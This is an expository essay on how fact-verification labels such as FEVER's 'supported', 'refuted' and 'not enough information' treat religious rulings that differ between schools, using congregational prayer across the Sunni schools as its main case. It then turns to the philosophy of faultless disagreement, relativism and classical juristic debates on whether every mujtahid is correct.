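# Verdict labels for normative claims that are true in one tradition and disputed in another

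## Fact verification and rulings that differ between schools

Automated fact-checking uses computer programs to decide whether a statement agrees with a body of evidence. The demand came first from journalism. *Automated Fact-Checking* (Zeng, Abumansour and Zubiaga, 2021) describes how human fact-checkers could not keep pace with what people post online, and how researchers set out to automate the more mechanical parts of the fact-checkers' work. Developers of large language models now apply it to their own systems. A program checks each statement in a model's answer, and the results feed a benchmark score or a factuality reward, a training signal that makes accurate answers more likely.

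A verifier is the program that checks statements, and today it is usually a language model itself. It gives each statement a verdict label, such as "supported" or "refuted". Researchers designed the most common set of labels in 2018 for statements drawn from Wikipedia. These labels work well for geography and the dates of events, but less well for "praying in congregation is an individual obligation", which one school of Islamic law teaches and three others do not. Millions of people now ask language models religious questions, so verifiers regularly have to label statements like this.

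### From an answer to a score

Suppose a user asks a language model about the Los Angeles riots. The model answers that the Rodney King riots took place in 1992 in the most populous county in the USA, that they began in June, and that local bakers gave free bread to the firefighters. A verification system checks this answer in four steps.

It begins by splitting the answer into atomic claims, the smallest statements someone could check separately. The four claims here cover the year, the county, the month and the bread. Each has to make sense without the rest of the answer, so "they began in June" becomes "the Rodney King riots began in June".

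The system then searches an evidence store, the collection of texts from which it may draw evidence. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) used the introductory sections of Wikipedia pages. Its program first fetched the pages closest to the claim, then picked out the most relevant sentences. Checking the county claim, one of the paper's examples, requires sentences from two pages, one placing the riots in Los Angeles County and the other naming that county as the most populous in the country.

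Next the verifier compares the claim with the sentences and returns a verdict. FEVER, a dataset of 185,445 claims, has three labels. A claim is "supported" if the evidence gives good reason to believe it and "refuted" if the evidence gives good reason to reject it. For example, the sentence "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island" refutes the claim that Fiji's largest island is Kauai, although it never mentions Fiji. A claim is labelled "not enough information" if the evidence source neither supports nor refutes it. In the riots answer, the year and the county are supported. The month is refuted because Wikipedia dates the riots to April and May, and the claim about bread is labelled "not enough information".

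The last step is to calculate a score. The simplest score is the share of atomic claims that the evidence supports, here two out of four, or 0.5. Leaving unsettled claims out of the count gives two out of three, about 0.67. Adding a point for each supported claim, subtracting one for each refuted claim and averaging over all four gives 0.25. The verdicts are the same in all three cases, so the score depends a good deal on how the scoring rule treats a claim that is neither supported nor refuted.

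Fact verification makes two assumptions that cause no trouble for claims about events and places. The first, as Zeng and colleagues point out, is that the reference material is reliable, whether it consists of texts or databases of facts. Reliable sources on a question of geography will mostly agree. The second is that a claim can be judged without context, since FEVER presents each claim with no speaker, audience or preceding question. The county claim needs none of these, but a claim about what a worshipper must do may need to specify which worshipper.

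Some systems also filter sentences before checking them. Zeng and colleagues give "He voted against the first gulf war" as a statement worth checking and "I think it's time to talk about the future" as an opinion that a fact-checker should skip. A religious ruling fits neither category well, but it is phrased as a fact and lacks an "I think", so a filter trained on examples like these could easily let it through to the verifier.

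### Schools of law

A school of Islamic law (*madhhab* in Arabic) is a tradition of jurists who share a method for deriving rulings and a body of earlier rulings. Sunni Islam, the larger of Islam's two main branches, has four principal schools, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, which took shape in the ninth and tenth centuries. The Hanafi school is strongest in South and Central Asia, the Maliki in North and West Africa, the Shafi'i in East Africa and Southeast Asia, and the Hanbali in parts of Arabia. For verification, each school counts as a position, meaning a body of doctrine with its own sources and rulings.

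All four schools start from the Qur'an and from reports of the Prophet's words and deeds, but they weigh this material differently. Hanbali jurists, for instance, prefer certain weaker reports about the Prophet to reasoning by analogy. Careful scholars using much the same texts can therefore reach different rulings on the same act.

The schools nevertheless recognise one another. The Amman Message is a modern statement of this, and its three points come from a conference that King Abdullah II of Jordan convened in July 2005. According to the Amman Message website, 200 scholars from 50 countries recognised the validity of eight schools there, including the four Sunni ones. Under the text they agreed, anyone who follows one of the eight is a Muslim, and nobody may declare that person an apostate. The text says the schools disagree only about the "branches" of religion, not its fundamentals,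 and calls disagreement over the branches "a mercy". It also bars anyone from issuing a ruling without the qualifications and methodology that the schools require.

Recognition of this kind is a judgement about schools and their followers. A Hanbali jurist who recognises the Shafi'i school need not agree with its ruling on a particular act, but cannot treat that ruling as a mere error of the sort a fact-checker would correct in a newspaper.

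Jewish law also has rulings that differ between communities. Joseph Karo's sixteenth-century code permits rice and beans at Passover, and many Sephardi Jews eat them. Moses Isserles's glosses on the code record the Ashkenazi custom of avoiding them, and traditional editions print both rulings on the same page. The claim "Jews may eat rice at Passover" is therefore correct by only one community's standard, though neither community thinks the other has abandoned the festival.

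### Congregational prayer

Muslims have five obligatory daily prayers, which they can perform alone or together behind a prayer leader. Islamic jurists have long debated whether joining the group is itself a duty. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026), a multiple-choice benchmark of Islamic knowledge for language models, uses this as a sample question. It lists group prayer as a communal obligation in the Shafi'i school, recommended in the Maliki school and an individual obligation in the Hanbali school. The sample includes no Hanafi ruling.

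An individual obligation (*fard 'ayn*) binds each person it covers, and another person's performance does not discharge it. A communal obligation (*fard kifaya*) binds the community as a whole, and once enough people have performed it, the rest are free of it. A confirmed sunna (*sunna mu'akkada*) is a practice the Prophet kept up and strongly encouraged, but it falls short of strict obligation.

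*The community at prayer* (2013), a chapter in Cambridge University Press's *Prayer in Islamic Thought and Practice*, confirms the three rulings and adds the missing one, that the Hanafis, like the Malikis, consider congregational prayer a confirmed sunna. The Yemeni scholar Badhib gives the same four rulings in *What Is the Ruling on Performing Prayer in Congregation (Salat Al-Jama’a)?* and adds that some Hanafi and Maliki jurists have preferred the view that it is a communal obligation. Hanbali Disciples' *The Obligation of Congregational Prayer* (2025) specifies whom the Hanbali duty covers more exactly than the other accounts do.

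| School | Main ruling | Conditions and disagreement inside the school |
|---|---|---|
| Hanafi | Confirmed sunna | Another opinion in the school: communal obligation |
| Maliki | Confirmed sunna | Another opinion in the school: communal obligation |
| Shafi'i | Communal obligation | Enough adult men must attend to make the prayer a visible emblem of Islam |
| Hanbali | Individual obligation | Covers free adult men able to attend, even on a journey; jurists disagree on whether wilfully praying alone voids the prayer, and most hold that it does not |

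*Salat al-Jama'ah*, a comparative chapter on five schools (the four Sunni ones and the Imami school of Shi'i Islam), disagrees with the other three accounts. It lists "most Shafi'is" among those who consider congregational prayer strongly recommended but neither individually nor communally obligatory. The difference may be partly one of emphasis. Rabbani, a contemporary scholar who answers questions on Islamic law, cites a Shafi'i commentary for the view that once enough people have discharged the communal duty, the prayer remains a confirmed sunna for everyone else. A summary written for individual worshippers could reasonably stress that part. But the chapter also expressly denies the communal duty, so emphasis cannot explain the whole difference. Communal obligation is the better-supported description of the main Shafi'i ruling because the other three accounts agree on it, but a verifier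 that retrieved only *Salat al-Jama'ah* would conclude otherwise.

If a healthy man with no excuse prays at home in a town where the mosque is well attended, the four schools give different answers on whether he had to go. On the Hanbali view he has sinned, although most Hanbalis would say that his prayer counts. On the Shafi'i view the people in the mosque have already met the town's obligation, and he has passed up something strongly recommended. Hanafis and Malikis would say he has neglected a confirmed sunna, which Hanafi jurists consider almost as strong as a duty.

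The schools disagree about how obligatory group prayer is, but not because one side has missed a text. Hanbali jurists cite a Qur'anic verse that has the Prophet lead a group in prayer in time of danger, and they reason that if the command holds in fear, it holds all the more in safety. Hanafi jurists derive their ruling from the Prophet's constant practice and from a report that ranks group prayer many times above prayer alone. Every school accepts the verse as scripture and agrees that group prayer is better.

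### Four ways to state the ruling

A language model can put this material into a sentence in several ways, and the wording changes what a verifier would have to check.

- A bare ruling names no school: "Praying in congregation is an individual obligation."
- An attributed claim names the school whose ruling it reports: "In the Hanbali school, praying in congregation is an individual obligation."
- A comparative claim reports a disagreement: "The Sunni schools differ on whether praying in congregation is an individual obligation."
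- A claim of consensus reports agreement: "All four Sunni schools hold that praying in congregation is an individual obligation."

The attributed claim looks like an ordinary fact about texts, which anyone with a reliable Hanbali manual can check, whatever their own religion. If "Hanafi" replaces "Hanbali", the same kind of evidence refutes the claim. However, "In the Hanbali school, a man who wilfully prays alone must repeat the prayer" reports a real opinion in the school but misstates the majority view. Specifying "most Hanbali jurists" or "some Hanbali jurists" would make the claim easier to check.

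Comparative claims are also about texts, but verifying one takes evidence from at least two schools, just as the county claim needed two Wikipedia pages. Claims of consensus are harder to support than to refute. One Shafi'i manual is enough to refute the example above, but supporting any such claim takes evidence from every school it covers, or a trustworthy scholar who has already compared them. Some claims of consensus do hold. For example, *The community at prayer* reports that scholars of all schools agree on the religious value of congregational prayer, and Rabbani makes the stronger claim that no established opinion of consequence ranks it below a confirmed sunna for men.

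A ruling stated without naming a school is a claim about what people must do. The schools' manuals can settle a claim about what a particular school teaches, but they contain incompatible answers to the unattributed one. Adding more manuals to the evidence store will not help, because they accurately record the schools' disagreement.

Splitting an answer into atomic claims can also produce a ruling with no school attached that the model never wrote. Suppose an answer reads, "Hanbali jurists regard congregational prayer as an individual obligation. Missing it without an excuse is a sin." A reader understands that the second sentence also describes the Hanbali view. The splitting program may drop that context and send the verifier only "missing congregational prayer without an excuse is a sin." The model reported the school's doctrine correctly, but its score then depends on a claim that isn't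 limited to that school.

Researchers could add two labels. "Contested" would mark a ruling stated without attribution when recognised positions, each documented in its own sources, give incompatible answers. "Attributed-correct" would mark a claim that correctly reports the ruling of the position it names, without judging whether that position is right. What happens to religious rulings under the existing labels, would either new label work better, and how would a factuality reward or a benchmark have to count them?

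## How the three FEVER labels treat a religious ruling

A verifier labelling the claim "praying in congregation is an individual obligation" must usually choose among the three FEVER labels, which Thorne and colleagues wrote for sentences about actors, countries and television series. Their methods for collecting and labelling those sentences explain much of how the ruling is labelled.

### How annotators made and labelled the claims

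Thorne and colleagues drew random sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular pages in a June 2017 copy of Wikipedia. Annotators used these sentences to write short claims, each about a single fact. They then altered the claims by rephrasing them, negating them, making them broader or narrower, or replacing part of them with something similar or dissimilar. For example, "Barack Obama toured the UK" might become "Barack Obama visited France". Some alterations kept a claim true and others made it false. The dataset included both the original and altered claims.

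The FEVER instructions required altered claims to be objective and checkable by anyone against public information. Annotators also had to avoid cautious wording such as "it is reported that". This made the claims more definite, but it steered annotators away from sentences that report somebody else's view, such as an attributed religious ruling.

Labelling was a separate task, in which an annotator saw the claim and the introduction of the relevant Wikipedia page but did not know which sentence the claim came from. Under the guideline, annotators had to imagine that they had only the sentences they had selected as evidence, and ask whether those sentences gave them stronger reason to believe or reject the claim. They could use common sense but not their own knowledge of the world. They chose "not enough information" (NEI) when a claim was too general or too specific for Wikipedia to settle.

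The three labels worked fairly well for encyclopedic claims. Five annotators each labelled the same 7,506 claims, and their agreement on Fleiss's kappa was 0.6841, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Thorne and colleagues also checked 227 examples themselves and found only four with the wrong label, though more had incomplete evidence.

Annotators could also keep a claim out of the dataset by flagging it. They flagged 6.63% of the claims as too vague or ambiguous, such as "Sons of Anarchy premiered", and Thorne and colleagues excluded these. The annotators later added guidelines to flag "controversial religious or social statements" as well. A conscientious annotator would probably have flagged the bare ruling on congregational prayer. One who had never heard of the disagreement might have let it through, since the sentence reads like a definition and gives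 no sign of a dispute.

Annotators could decline to label a sentence, but a verifier that uses only FEVER's three labels has to return "supported", "refuted" or NEI for whatever it receives.

### Shakira's citizenship and the schools' rulings

FEVER's annotators faced a problem that resembles the disagreement between schools. For the claim "Shakira is Canadian", the evidence was a sentence calling her a Colombian singer. A person can be a citizen of two countries, so Thorne and colleagues told annotators to choose NEI unless they found something more explicit, such as a statement that Canada had denied her citizenship. Many people would instead call the original sentence a refutation. Evidence that gives a different answer refutes a claim only when there can be just one answer, as with a place of birth.

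Whether a Shafi'i manual refutes the bare ruling therefore depends on whether two schools' rulings can both be true, as a person can hold two citizenships, or exclude each other, as two birthplaces do. As reports of doctrine, both can be true, because the Hanbali school can teach that group prayer is an individual obligation while the Shafi'i school teaches something else. Ally, a scholar answering a question about prayer in the mosque, calls the Hanbali view "a valid legal opinion" and explains that the obligation does not exist in the Shafi'i school. He does not present the Shafi'i ruling as a disproof of the Hanbali one.

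Read as instructions to one man on one evening, the two rulings cannot both apply, just as a person cannot have two birthplaces. When the mosque is full, an individual obligation still binds him, but a communal one does not, because enough others have fulfilled it.

Some other pairs of rulings are compatible even in this practical sense. In the Shafi'i commentary quoted by Rabbani, group prayer remains a confirmed sunna for other worshippers, which is also the main Hanafi and Maliki ruling. A Shafi'i text therefore need not refute the claim that group prayer is a confirmed sunna. An annotator would have to work this out for each pair of rulings, using legal knowledge that annotators were supposed to leave aside under FEVER's guidelines.

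One of the added guidelines reads "Multiple citizenships can exist." If there were a similar line for schools of law, a Shafi'i manual would no longer refute the bare ruling, and the verdict would be NEI. This would be an improvement, because a verifier could not use one school's book to declare another school wrong. But a Hanbali manual would still support the claim that group prayer is an individual obligation, a Shafi'i manual would still support the claim that it is a communal one, and the verifier could mark both as supported. Two supported claims do no harm in the case of citizenship, since Shakira could be both Colombian and Canadian, but a worshipper who reads two supported rulings still does not know whether he has to go to the mosque. The citizenship guideline is a good reason to withhold "refuted" from a bare ruling, but it does not cover when to withhold "supported".

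### One ruling, four evidence stores

To show the effect of the evidence store, the table below keeps each claim fixed and changes the texts it is checked against. The labels come from applying FEVER's guideline question by hand to four stores, treating individual and communal obligation as incompatible. The Hanbali text is the answer published by Hanbali Disciples, the Shafi'i text is the commentary in Rabbani, and the survey by Badhib stands in for a comparative encyclopedia. The last two columns test attributed claims, one correct and one incorrect.

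| Evidence store | "Praying in congregation is an individual obligation" | The same, with "In the Hanbali school" | The same, with "In the Shafi'i school" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanbali manual only | Supported | Supported | NEI |
| Shafi'i manual only | Refuted (NEI if the Shakira rule applies) | NEI | Refuted |
| Comparative encyclopedia | No label fits, since some passages support it and others refute it | Supported | Refuted |
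| No relevant text | NEI | NEI | NEI |

When the ruling is stated without naming a school, it can receive any of the three labels, depending on which books are in the evidence store. The ruling's wording and each school's law stay the same, so the choice of books largely determines the verdict.

The comparative encyclopedia is the most informative of the four stores, but none of the three labels fits the evidence in it. It contains passages that support the claim and passages that refute it, so NEI does not fit. Later datasets added a fourth label for conflicting evidence. With only three labels, the verdict depends on how a program combines the passages it retrieves.

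Programs differ a good deal in how they handle conflicting evidence. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) describes a competition in which 23 teams built verifiers for FEVER. A team from Columbia University compared the claim with each piece of evidence separately and took a majority vote. Badhib lists three positions, and two of them reject an individual obligation, so a vote among them would refute the bare ruling. Two other teams discarded inconsistent evidence, so their verdict would depend on what they discarded. The winning team joined all its evidence into one string and classified the whole, and the result for Badhib's survey is hard to predict. A school's ruling does not become wrong because other schools outnumber it, though voting is a sensible way to deal with a stray error in Wikipedia.

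Even a store of only Hanbali books may contain both answers. Abu Amina Elias' *Imam al-Nawawi on Congregational Prayer* reproduces an Arabic passage by the Hanbali jurist Ibn Qudamah, who writes that group prayer is obligatory for the five daily prayers. He names earlier scholars who agreed, but adds that Malik and Abu Hanifa, the founders of the Maliki and Hanafi schools, did not make it obligatory. A program that retrieved only the end of this passage could label the Hanbali ruling as refuted.

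The verdicts on the attributed claims are much more stable. The correct claim is labelled "supported" and the incorrect one "refuted" as long as the evidence includes the right book. Without that book, either claim is labelled NEI.

Verdicts on ordinary facts can also change with more evidence. After the FEVER competition, volunteers reviewed evidence that the teams' programs had found for 618 claims. They identified 87 claims labelled NEI that the new evidence could settle, 44 as supported and 43 as refuted. For a bare ruling, more evidence can instead make the verdict less certain, because a Hanbali manual alone supports the claim but adding a Shafi'i manual unsettles the verdict.

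The three labels can therefore handle an attributed ruling if the verifier retrieves the school's text and knows whose text it is. The sentence in which Hanbali Disciples state the duty does not mention the Hanbali school, so a reader learns the school from the website's name. FEVER's annotators could use a page's title to work out what a sentence referred to. A verifier that receives sentences without a title or author cannot do this.

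Comparative texts may also leave out the schools' names. A fatwa from the Palestinian An-Najah National University reports that some scholars consider group prayer a confirmed sunna and others a duty, but it does not link either view to a school. Such a page is enough to show that scholars disagree, but not to settle a claim about the Hanbalis.

Sources can also disagree about what a school teaches. For example, *Salat al-Jama'ah* reports a different Shafi'i ruling from the other sources. This is an ordinary factual disagreement, which a researcher can resolve by consulting more Shafi'i books.

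### Counting "not enough information" as false

Many systems built since FEVER use only two labels. *TRUE* (2022), a benchmark for methods that check whether a text agrees with its source, converted 11 datasets to the labels "consistent" and "inconsistent". It labeled FEVER's supported claims consistent and both its refuted and NEI claims inconsistent. Of the 18,209 FEVER examples in the benchmark, 35.1% are labeled consistent.

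The change made sense because the 11 datasets covered summaries, dialogue and paraphrases as well as fact verification, and two labels made them comparable. Developers also often want to filter out any sentence that the source does not support, whatever the reason. *TRUE* defines consistency strictly by the given text, so "inconsistent" is a fair label for an unsupported claim, but it is misleading if someone reads it as "false".

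In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the labels "true" and "false". They studied a method that removes doubtful claims from a language model's answer, and they needed a label for every claim to measure how well the method worked. They used gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to assign the labels. Their prompt told it to answer "true" if a reference text supported the claim well and "false" if the text contradicted the claim or did not support it well. Ambiguous claims also counted as false, and the prompt did not allow an empty answer.

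One of the worked examples in the prompt is the claim that Michael Scott, a character in the television series *The Office*, founded the Michael Scott Paper Company. The reference text mentions only his job at another firm, so the prompt gives "false" as the right answer, even though he does found the company in the series. Annotators following FEVER's guidelines would have labeled the claim NEI.

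The instruction makes more sense in the setting Chen and colleagues wrote it for. They assume the reference text contains the information needed to answer the question, so a claim it doesn't support is quite likely to be invented. A system that checks religious answers cannot assume this unless its evidence store covers every school that an answer might mention. Even in the easier setting, labellers often disagreed. Two graduate students who labelled 200 claims from biographies agreed on 73.0% of them, and the model's labels matched one student's on 76.5% and the other's on 77.0%.

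Under the two-label prompt, the bare ruling is true with the Hanbali manual and false with the other three stores. In two of those three, the opposite claim, "Praying in congregation is not an individual obligation," is also false. With no relevant text, both claims are false because they are unsupported, and with the comparative encyclopedia, both are false because they are ambiguous. But a claim and its denial cannot both be false in any ordinary sense. NEI avoids this contradiction because a verifier can withhold judgement on both.

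Attributed claims are also affected. If the store holds only a Shafi'i manual, the correct claim about the Hanbali school is now labelled false, just like the incorrect claim about the Shafi'i school. With three labels, the correct claim was NEI and the incorrect one was refuted. A developer who sees two claims labelled false cannot tell whether the model misreported a school's doctrine or the store lacked a book. These problems need different fixes, but a factuality reward based on the labels would penalise the model for both.

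### Ambiguous and wrong labels in existing benchmarks

Unclear claims affect benchmark results even when they don't involve a religious ruling. For *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected examples from 14 fact-verification benchmarks in fields ranging from news to medicine and law. Each example paired a statement with a document, and the verifier had to decide whether the document supported the statement. Where a benchmark had a separate label for contradiction, the researchers merged it with the label for missing support.

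Before testing any verifier, they asked a language model to remove statements that nobody could check, including vague and subjective ones, which cut about 42% of the examples. They then looked for doubtful labels among the remaining 1,749. Four language models judged each example, and where a model disagreed with the benchmark's label, three further model-based checks assessed its reasoning. The examples that passed these checks went to human annotators, who inspected 344 of them and found 117 with the wrong label (6.7% of the 1,749) and 159 that were ambiguous (9.1%).

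Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the ranking of the verifiers. MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically for verification, fell from second to fifth of nine. The two best models agreed 69.2% of the time on the ambiguous examples, compared with 85.3% on the cleaned set. These models are no longer current, but because the problem is in the labels, it would affect a newer model's score too.

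Seo and colleagues warn against applying the combined figure of about 16% to the original benchmarks, because they had filtered and balanced the examples and not inspected all of them by hand. The causes of the ambiguity matter more for religious rulings. The largest group of ambiguous examples, 37.7%, had incomplete or indirect information in the document. Others had a word with several meanings, or depended on background knowledge or on how to round a number. None of the named categories covers a claim on which authorities disagree.

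The test's format helps explain the gap, because each statement comes with only one document and so no example can show two documents disagreeing. A bare ruling paired with a Hanbali manual would look clearly supported, and the same ruling paired with a Shafi'i manual would look clearly refuted. Human annotators might find nothing debatable in either example, so careful cleaning of this kind could leave both labels in place. A benchmark could then reward a verifier for accepting a ruling in one example and rejecting it in another.

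### FEVER's design and its later use

FEVER is not to blame for all of this. It collected claims about encyclopedic facts and told annotators to flag religious controversies. It also avoids the labels "true" and "false" because it does not treat Wikipedia as the only source worth consulting. In FEVER, "supported" means that a particular source supports the claim.

On this reading, the first two verdicts on the bare ruling are compatible. A Hanbali manual supports it and a Shafi'i manual does not, so a user who can see which book the verifier consulted learns something correct from either verdict. A later system introduces an error if it drops the name of the source and presents "supported" or "refuted" as a judgement on the claim itself. Merging NEI with "refuted" is a second error, and neither error was part of FEVER.

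The defence is limited because Thorne and colleagues foresaw reuse, expecting that systems developed on FEVER would also work with other collections of texts. The design itself also has a gap, because it has no label for a source that both supports and refutes a claim. They found such conflicts in Wikipedia, where one page ranked Pakistan's economy 41st in the world and another ranked it 42nd. But new evidence contradicted the annotators' evidence in only five of the 961 program errors they examined, and some of those came from confusing one person or thing with another.

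At that rate, a fourth label would have been of little use for Wikipedia, so leaving it out was reasonable. A comparative work of Islamic law differs because its purpose is to record where the schools disagree. Developers who put such a work in an evidence store and keep FEVER's labels unchanged are responsible for the resulting verdicts.

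## What it means for a ruling to be true within a tradition

Whether two schools' differing rulings can both be true depends on what makes a ruling true. Philosophers have given several answers, mostly for claims about taste and morality, and Muslim jurists argued about the question for centuries in their own terms. Only some of these answers allow a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" on a ruling that names no school.

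### An argument that someone must be wrong

Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement*, calls a disagreement faultless if one person believes a proposition, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. People often think such disagreements are possible, as when two museum visitors look carefully at the same pictures and disagree about whether Matisse is better than Picasso. Kölbel lists moral value, along with taste and probability, among the topics where faultless disagreement seems possible.

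Kölbel then sets out a short argument that two people can never disagree without one of them being mistaken. The version here replaces the original example of painting with congregational prayer. A Hanbali believes that congregational prayer is an individual obligation, and a Shafi'i believes that it is not. If it is, the Shafi'i believes something untrue, and if it isn't, the Hanbali does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them has made a mistake.

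The argument relies on ordinary logic and two principles. The first is that "it is true that p" holds exactly when p does, and the second is that believing a proposition that is not true is a mistake. Anyone who thinks both jurists are right must reject one of these principles or deny that the jurists really disagree.

### Realism and takhti'a

Realists accept the conclusion. They hold that God's law either requires a healthy man to join the congregation or does not, regardless of what the schools teach. Hallaq, a historian of Islamic law, writes that jurists established legal theory to find the rulings God had decreed. Yaqeen Institute's *Difference of Opinion* presents a modern version of this view, in which believers discover the meaning of scripture rather than invent it.

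Kölbel objects that plain realism treats an argument about whether sardines are tasty like one about how many people are in a room. Under a milder realism, which he finds in the philosopher Crispin Wright's work, both people may have reasoned without fault even though one of them ends up with a false belief. This puzzles Kölbel, because someone who reasoned without fault, and whose evidence did not settle the question, should not have formed a view.

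Muslim jurists developed a milder realism of this sort, called *takhti'a* (finding error). It concerns *ijtihad*, the effort to derive rulings from scripture, by a *mujtahid*, a jurist qualified to do so. In *From Norm Evaluation to Norm Construction* (in Bouhafa's *Towards New Perspectives on Ethics in Islam*, 2021), Bou Akl quotes the Prophet's saying that a judge who makes this effort earns two rewards if he reaches the truth and one if he misses it. This implies that there is a right answer, but that a judge who makes the effort and misses it does not sin. It also suggests a reply to Kölbel. A judge with a case before him and a man who hears the call to prayer cannot hold back, so each may have to act on a belief that could be false.

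Namazi's *Ijtihad*, a Shi'i account of the debate, says that Shi'i scholars in general, including al-Tusi and al-Hilli, held takhti'a, the view that a mujtahid can be wrong. Some Sunnis, including al-Amidi and Abu Ishaq al-Isfara'ini, held it too, but Namazi says most Sunni scholars held the opposite view, *taswib* (finding correct), that every mujtahid is right. *The Classical Juristic Debate on Whether Every Mujtahid was Correct* (2023) says instead that most scholars believed there was one correct answer, which God knows but we don't know with certainty, and so they respected other qualified opinions.

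The conflict may come from the slogan "every mujtahid is correct", which Bou Akl says has two meanings. In the moderate sense, a right answer exists but a jurist is not to blame for missing it, which is very close to takhti'a. In the radical sense, no right answer exists until the jurist reaches one. A historian who counts the moderates as supporters of taswib will find a different majority view from one who counts them as believers in a single right answer.

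### Al-Ghazali's case for many correct answers

The Shafi'i jurist and theologian al-Ghazali (d. 1111) defended the radical sense after holding the moderate one earlier in his career. He limited it to questions that scripture does not settle clearly. He held that questions about explicit legal texts, the principles of legal theory and matters of rational theology, such as God's existence, have one correct answer, and that a scholar who gives a different answer is in error. On other questions, he says, the ruling follows whatever the mujtahid judges most probable.

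Al-Ghazali also argues that a rational proof leads everyone to the same conclusion, but the signs that jurists use in uncertain cases affect people differently. The standard example is the ban on usury in certain goods, which jurists extend to other goods by asking what the original ones have in common. Abu Hanifa thought the relevant feature was that people sell them by measure, while al-Shafi'i thought it was that people eat them. Al-Ghazali holds that both jurists are correct, because each feature is a sign for the jurist who finds it convincing, not the reason in itself. He compares this to finding a picture beautiful, and explains some disagreements by temperament. For example, the early caliph Abu Bakr favoured equal stipends for all Muslims, while his successor Umar favoured larger ones for greater merit.

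Al-Ghazali's other argument starts from the premise, accepted by nearly all parties, that a jurist who errs on an uncertain question has not sinned. Al-Ghazali defines an obligation as something that brings blame or punishment if a person omits it. Nobody blames the jurist for missing a predetermined answer, so he has no obligation to find one and must rule by what he thinks probable. Al-Ghazali rejects the objection that the jurist is obliged to find the right answer but forgiven if he fails, because it contradicts this definition. The argument will therefore persuade only those who share his definition. The philosopher and jurist Averroes, who later wrote an abridgement of al-Ghazali's book, held that the jurist does have this obligation and is forgiven for failing.

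Critics also asked what a mujtahid could be looking for if there was nothing to find. Al-Isfara'ini said that the doctrine began in sophistry and ended in heresy. The objections were serious enough for al-Ghazali to add a clarifying chapter after copies of his book had spread. Al-Ghazali still requires a mujtahid to be qualified and to examine all the available evidence, and the answer the mujtahid reaches then binds him, so jurists cannot choose as they please.

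It is unclear whether congregational prayer falls within the area where al-Ghazali allows several correct answers. The Hanbali argument infers a duty to pray in congregation in safety from a verse about prayer in danger, which looks like the uncertain reasoning he had in mind. A Hanbali could reply that the inference is plain. Bou Akl also mentions a Hanbali position in legal theory on which even uncertain questions have one correct answer. Hanbalis may therefore reject the theory that would make every school right about congregational prayer.

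### "These and those" in the Talmud

At Eruvin 13b in the Talmud, two schools of early rabbis, Beit Hillel and Beit Shammai, each insist for three years that the law follows their own opinion. A divine voice declares, "Both these and those are the words of the living God," and adds that the law follows Beit Hillel. The passage appears in *Hillel and Shammai*, a collection of texts from Sefaria, an online library of Jewish writings. Sefaria's *Paradoxes of Oral Torah* explains that the law follows Beit Hillel because its students were kind and taught their opponents' opinions before their own.

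In the second collection, the medieval rabbi Ritva also reports that French rabbis asked how both opinions could be God's words if one forbids what the other permits. They answered that God showed Moses forty-nine ways to forbid and forty-nine ways to permit each thing, and left the decision to the sages of each generation. Like al-Ghazali's view, this leaves the ruling to scholars, but here the scholars' decision settles it for the whole community.

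According to *These and Those Are the Words of the Living God, but …*, the Jerusalem Talmud cited the saying only for its ruling in favour of Beit Hillel and played down the idea that Beit Shammai's teachings were also God's words.

The passage distinguishes whether an opinion is part of divine teaching from whether it is the law, a distinction that a bare ruling leaves out. Beit Shammai's opinion can be a genuine part of divine teaching and still be the wrong answer to "What is the law?" A labeller therefore can't conclude that a ruling remains open just because two respected opinions are on record, since the tradition may have a procedure for choosing between them.

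### Stating a law without endorsing it

People can say what a religious law requires without believing that anyone ought to obey it. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz called such remarks detached statements. *Detached Statements* (McBride, 2017) quotes an example in which an Orthodox Jew who knows little of the law asks a Catholic friend, an expert in it, what he should do. The friend tells him, and both understand that this is what he ought to do from the Orthodox point of view. A rabbi could use the same words as a committed statement, meaning that the man really ought to do it.

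McBride argues that the two statements have different truth conditions. The rabbi's is true only if the man really ought to do the act. McBride reads the Catholic's with the "ought" applying to the whole conditional: you ought to make it the case that, if you intend to follow Orthodox law, you do the act. The man can comply by doing the act or by giving up the intention. If the statement instead meant "if you intend to follow Orthodox law, you ought to do it", merely forming the intention would create a real duty.

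The proposal rules out some absurd results. It may be true that a person ought to be such that, if he intends to be a serial killer, he murders several people. It does not follow that anyone with that intention ought to murder. He ought to drop the intention, because the moral rule against murder takes priority.

A detached statement applies a tradition's law to a person, while an attributed claim only describes that law. "In the Hanbali school, group prayer is an individual obligation" is an attributed claim, and "you ought to join the congregation", said by an outsider to a Hanbali, is a detached statement. Both depend on what Hanbali law requires, so a verifier could check the detached statement against the same manual, given the addressee and the point of view from which the speaker was talking.

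### Contextualism and relativism

Contextualists say that a ruling stated without naming a tradition still refers to a standard the speaker leaves unstated. "Apples are delicious" means roughly that apples taste good to the speaker, and "group prayer is an individual obligation" would mean that it is one by the standards of the speaker's school. A Hanbali who affirms this ruling and a Shafi'i who denies it can then both be right, because each is talking about the standards of their own school.

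MacFarlane (2006), in *Relativism and Disagreement*, objects that this view fails to account for disagreement. If John says "My name is John" and someone else says "My name is not John", they do not contradict each other, but people who argue about taste think they are contradicting each other. This could be fixed if everyone in a conversation shared a standard, as the philosopher Keith DeRose proposes for claims about knowledge. MacFarlane answers that people also disagree across conversations, such as when two research teams that have never met publish opposite conclusions about an epidemic. The same difficulty arises for two jurists who wrote centuries apart.

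Relativists hold that the same proposition can be true by one standard and false by another. Their usual examples are taste, humour and likelihood, but the standard could also be a school of law. Kölbel replaces the principle that it is a mistake to believe something untrue with the principle that it is a mistake to believe something untrue in one's own perspective. Under this principle, the Hanbali and the Shafi'i can hold contradictory beliefs without either making a mistake.

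MacFarlane thinks that two sides really disagree only if each can say that the other is wrong. On his account, truth depends on the person judging a claim as well as the person making it. *Making Sense of Relative Truth* (MacFarlane 2005) calls this assessment-sensitivity. A claim is accurate, for a given assessor, if it is true in the world where the speaker made it and by the assessor's own standard. On an account like Kölbel's, the standard would be the speaker's.

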